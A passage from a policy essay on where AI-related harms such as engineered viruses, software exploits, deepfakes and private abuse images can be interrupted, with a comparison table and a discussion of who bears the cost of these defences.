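The last step, installing repairs, has long been slow. Verizon, a US telecommunications company, estimated in its 2024 report on data breaches that organisations took about 55 days to repair half of the flaws on a US government list of those already under attack. Scanning for these flaws across the internet typically began within 5 days of their publication. These figures predate the strongest current models, which could speed up attackers or defenders. Releasing a repair can also help attackers, because it can show them where the flaw is in systems that have not yet installed it.

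AI can also find flaws faster than people can repair them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies and maintainers of open-source software access to its Mythos model for defensive work. It said at the time that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired. Most of the reports were new, so the figure does not show how many flaws will eventually be repaired, but it suggests that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to checking reports, writing repairs and installing them.

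Attacks that deceive people require different defences from attacks that exploit software. A software patch can't stop a scam call, but a bank can delay or block the payment.

### Where each kind of harm can be interrupted

| Harm | What it depends on | Who can intervene | Best realistic result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus made from ordered DNA | A physical delivery | DNA companies, makers of DNA machines | The attack never takes place |
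| Attack on a software flaw | A computer without the repair | Software developers, owners of the computer | The attack fails on repaired machines |
| Deepfake shared online | A platform that carries it | Platforms, victims, regulators | Fewer people see it |
| Image made and kept in private | Nothing beyond the operator's computer | Nobody, unless police find it | No barrier at this stage |

Refusing a DNA order is the strongest of these measures because the attacker has to obtain a physical object. Patching can fully protect a well-run company against a particular flaw but leave a hospital with old equipment exposed. Removing a picture limits harm that has already begun, but it cannot make people forget what they saw or delete copies they saved.

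Platforms cannot match an image that never leaves the operator's computer. Criminal law may prohibit making or possessing the image, but it can be enforced only if someone discovers it. Removing a generator's safeguards is also most useful to an offender in this situation. The person in the picture may never learn of it, but IWF argues that viewing such material can increase the risk that the viewer will go on to abuse a child in person.

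### Who bears the cost

These barriers protect against the same harm from any source, including closed models whose safeguards fail and criminals who use no AI. They remain useful when a stronger open model appears, and defenders can improve them after a model's release. IWF's *Child Sexual Abuse Material Online* says blocking is worthwhile even if offenders move elsewhere, because each barrier reduces the material's circulation.

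Critics can fairly object that stopping harm at this stage lets the people who create a risk shift the burden of dealing with it to those it harms. A developer gains customers by publishing an image model, while the woman whose face someone puts in a deepfake has to search for copies and request their removal. Volunteers who maintain free software receive more reports of flaws but not necessarily more help fixing them. DNA companies that screen orders carefully have to pay experts and may lose business to less careful competitors.

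The objection is strongest for images, because even a perfect removal system can act only after someone has posted the picture. It is weaker for DNA screening and patching, which can prevent the harm and would be worth having even if no open model existed. In those fields the dispute is mainly about who pays. Governments could fund repairs to widely used free software, require all DNA companies to screen so that careful ones aren't at a disadvantage, and charge AI developers part of the cost. For images, they could require platforms to look for altered copies as well as identical ones, which would shift some of the searching from victims to companies that already have the software for it.
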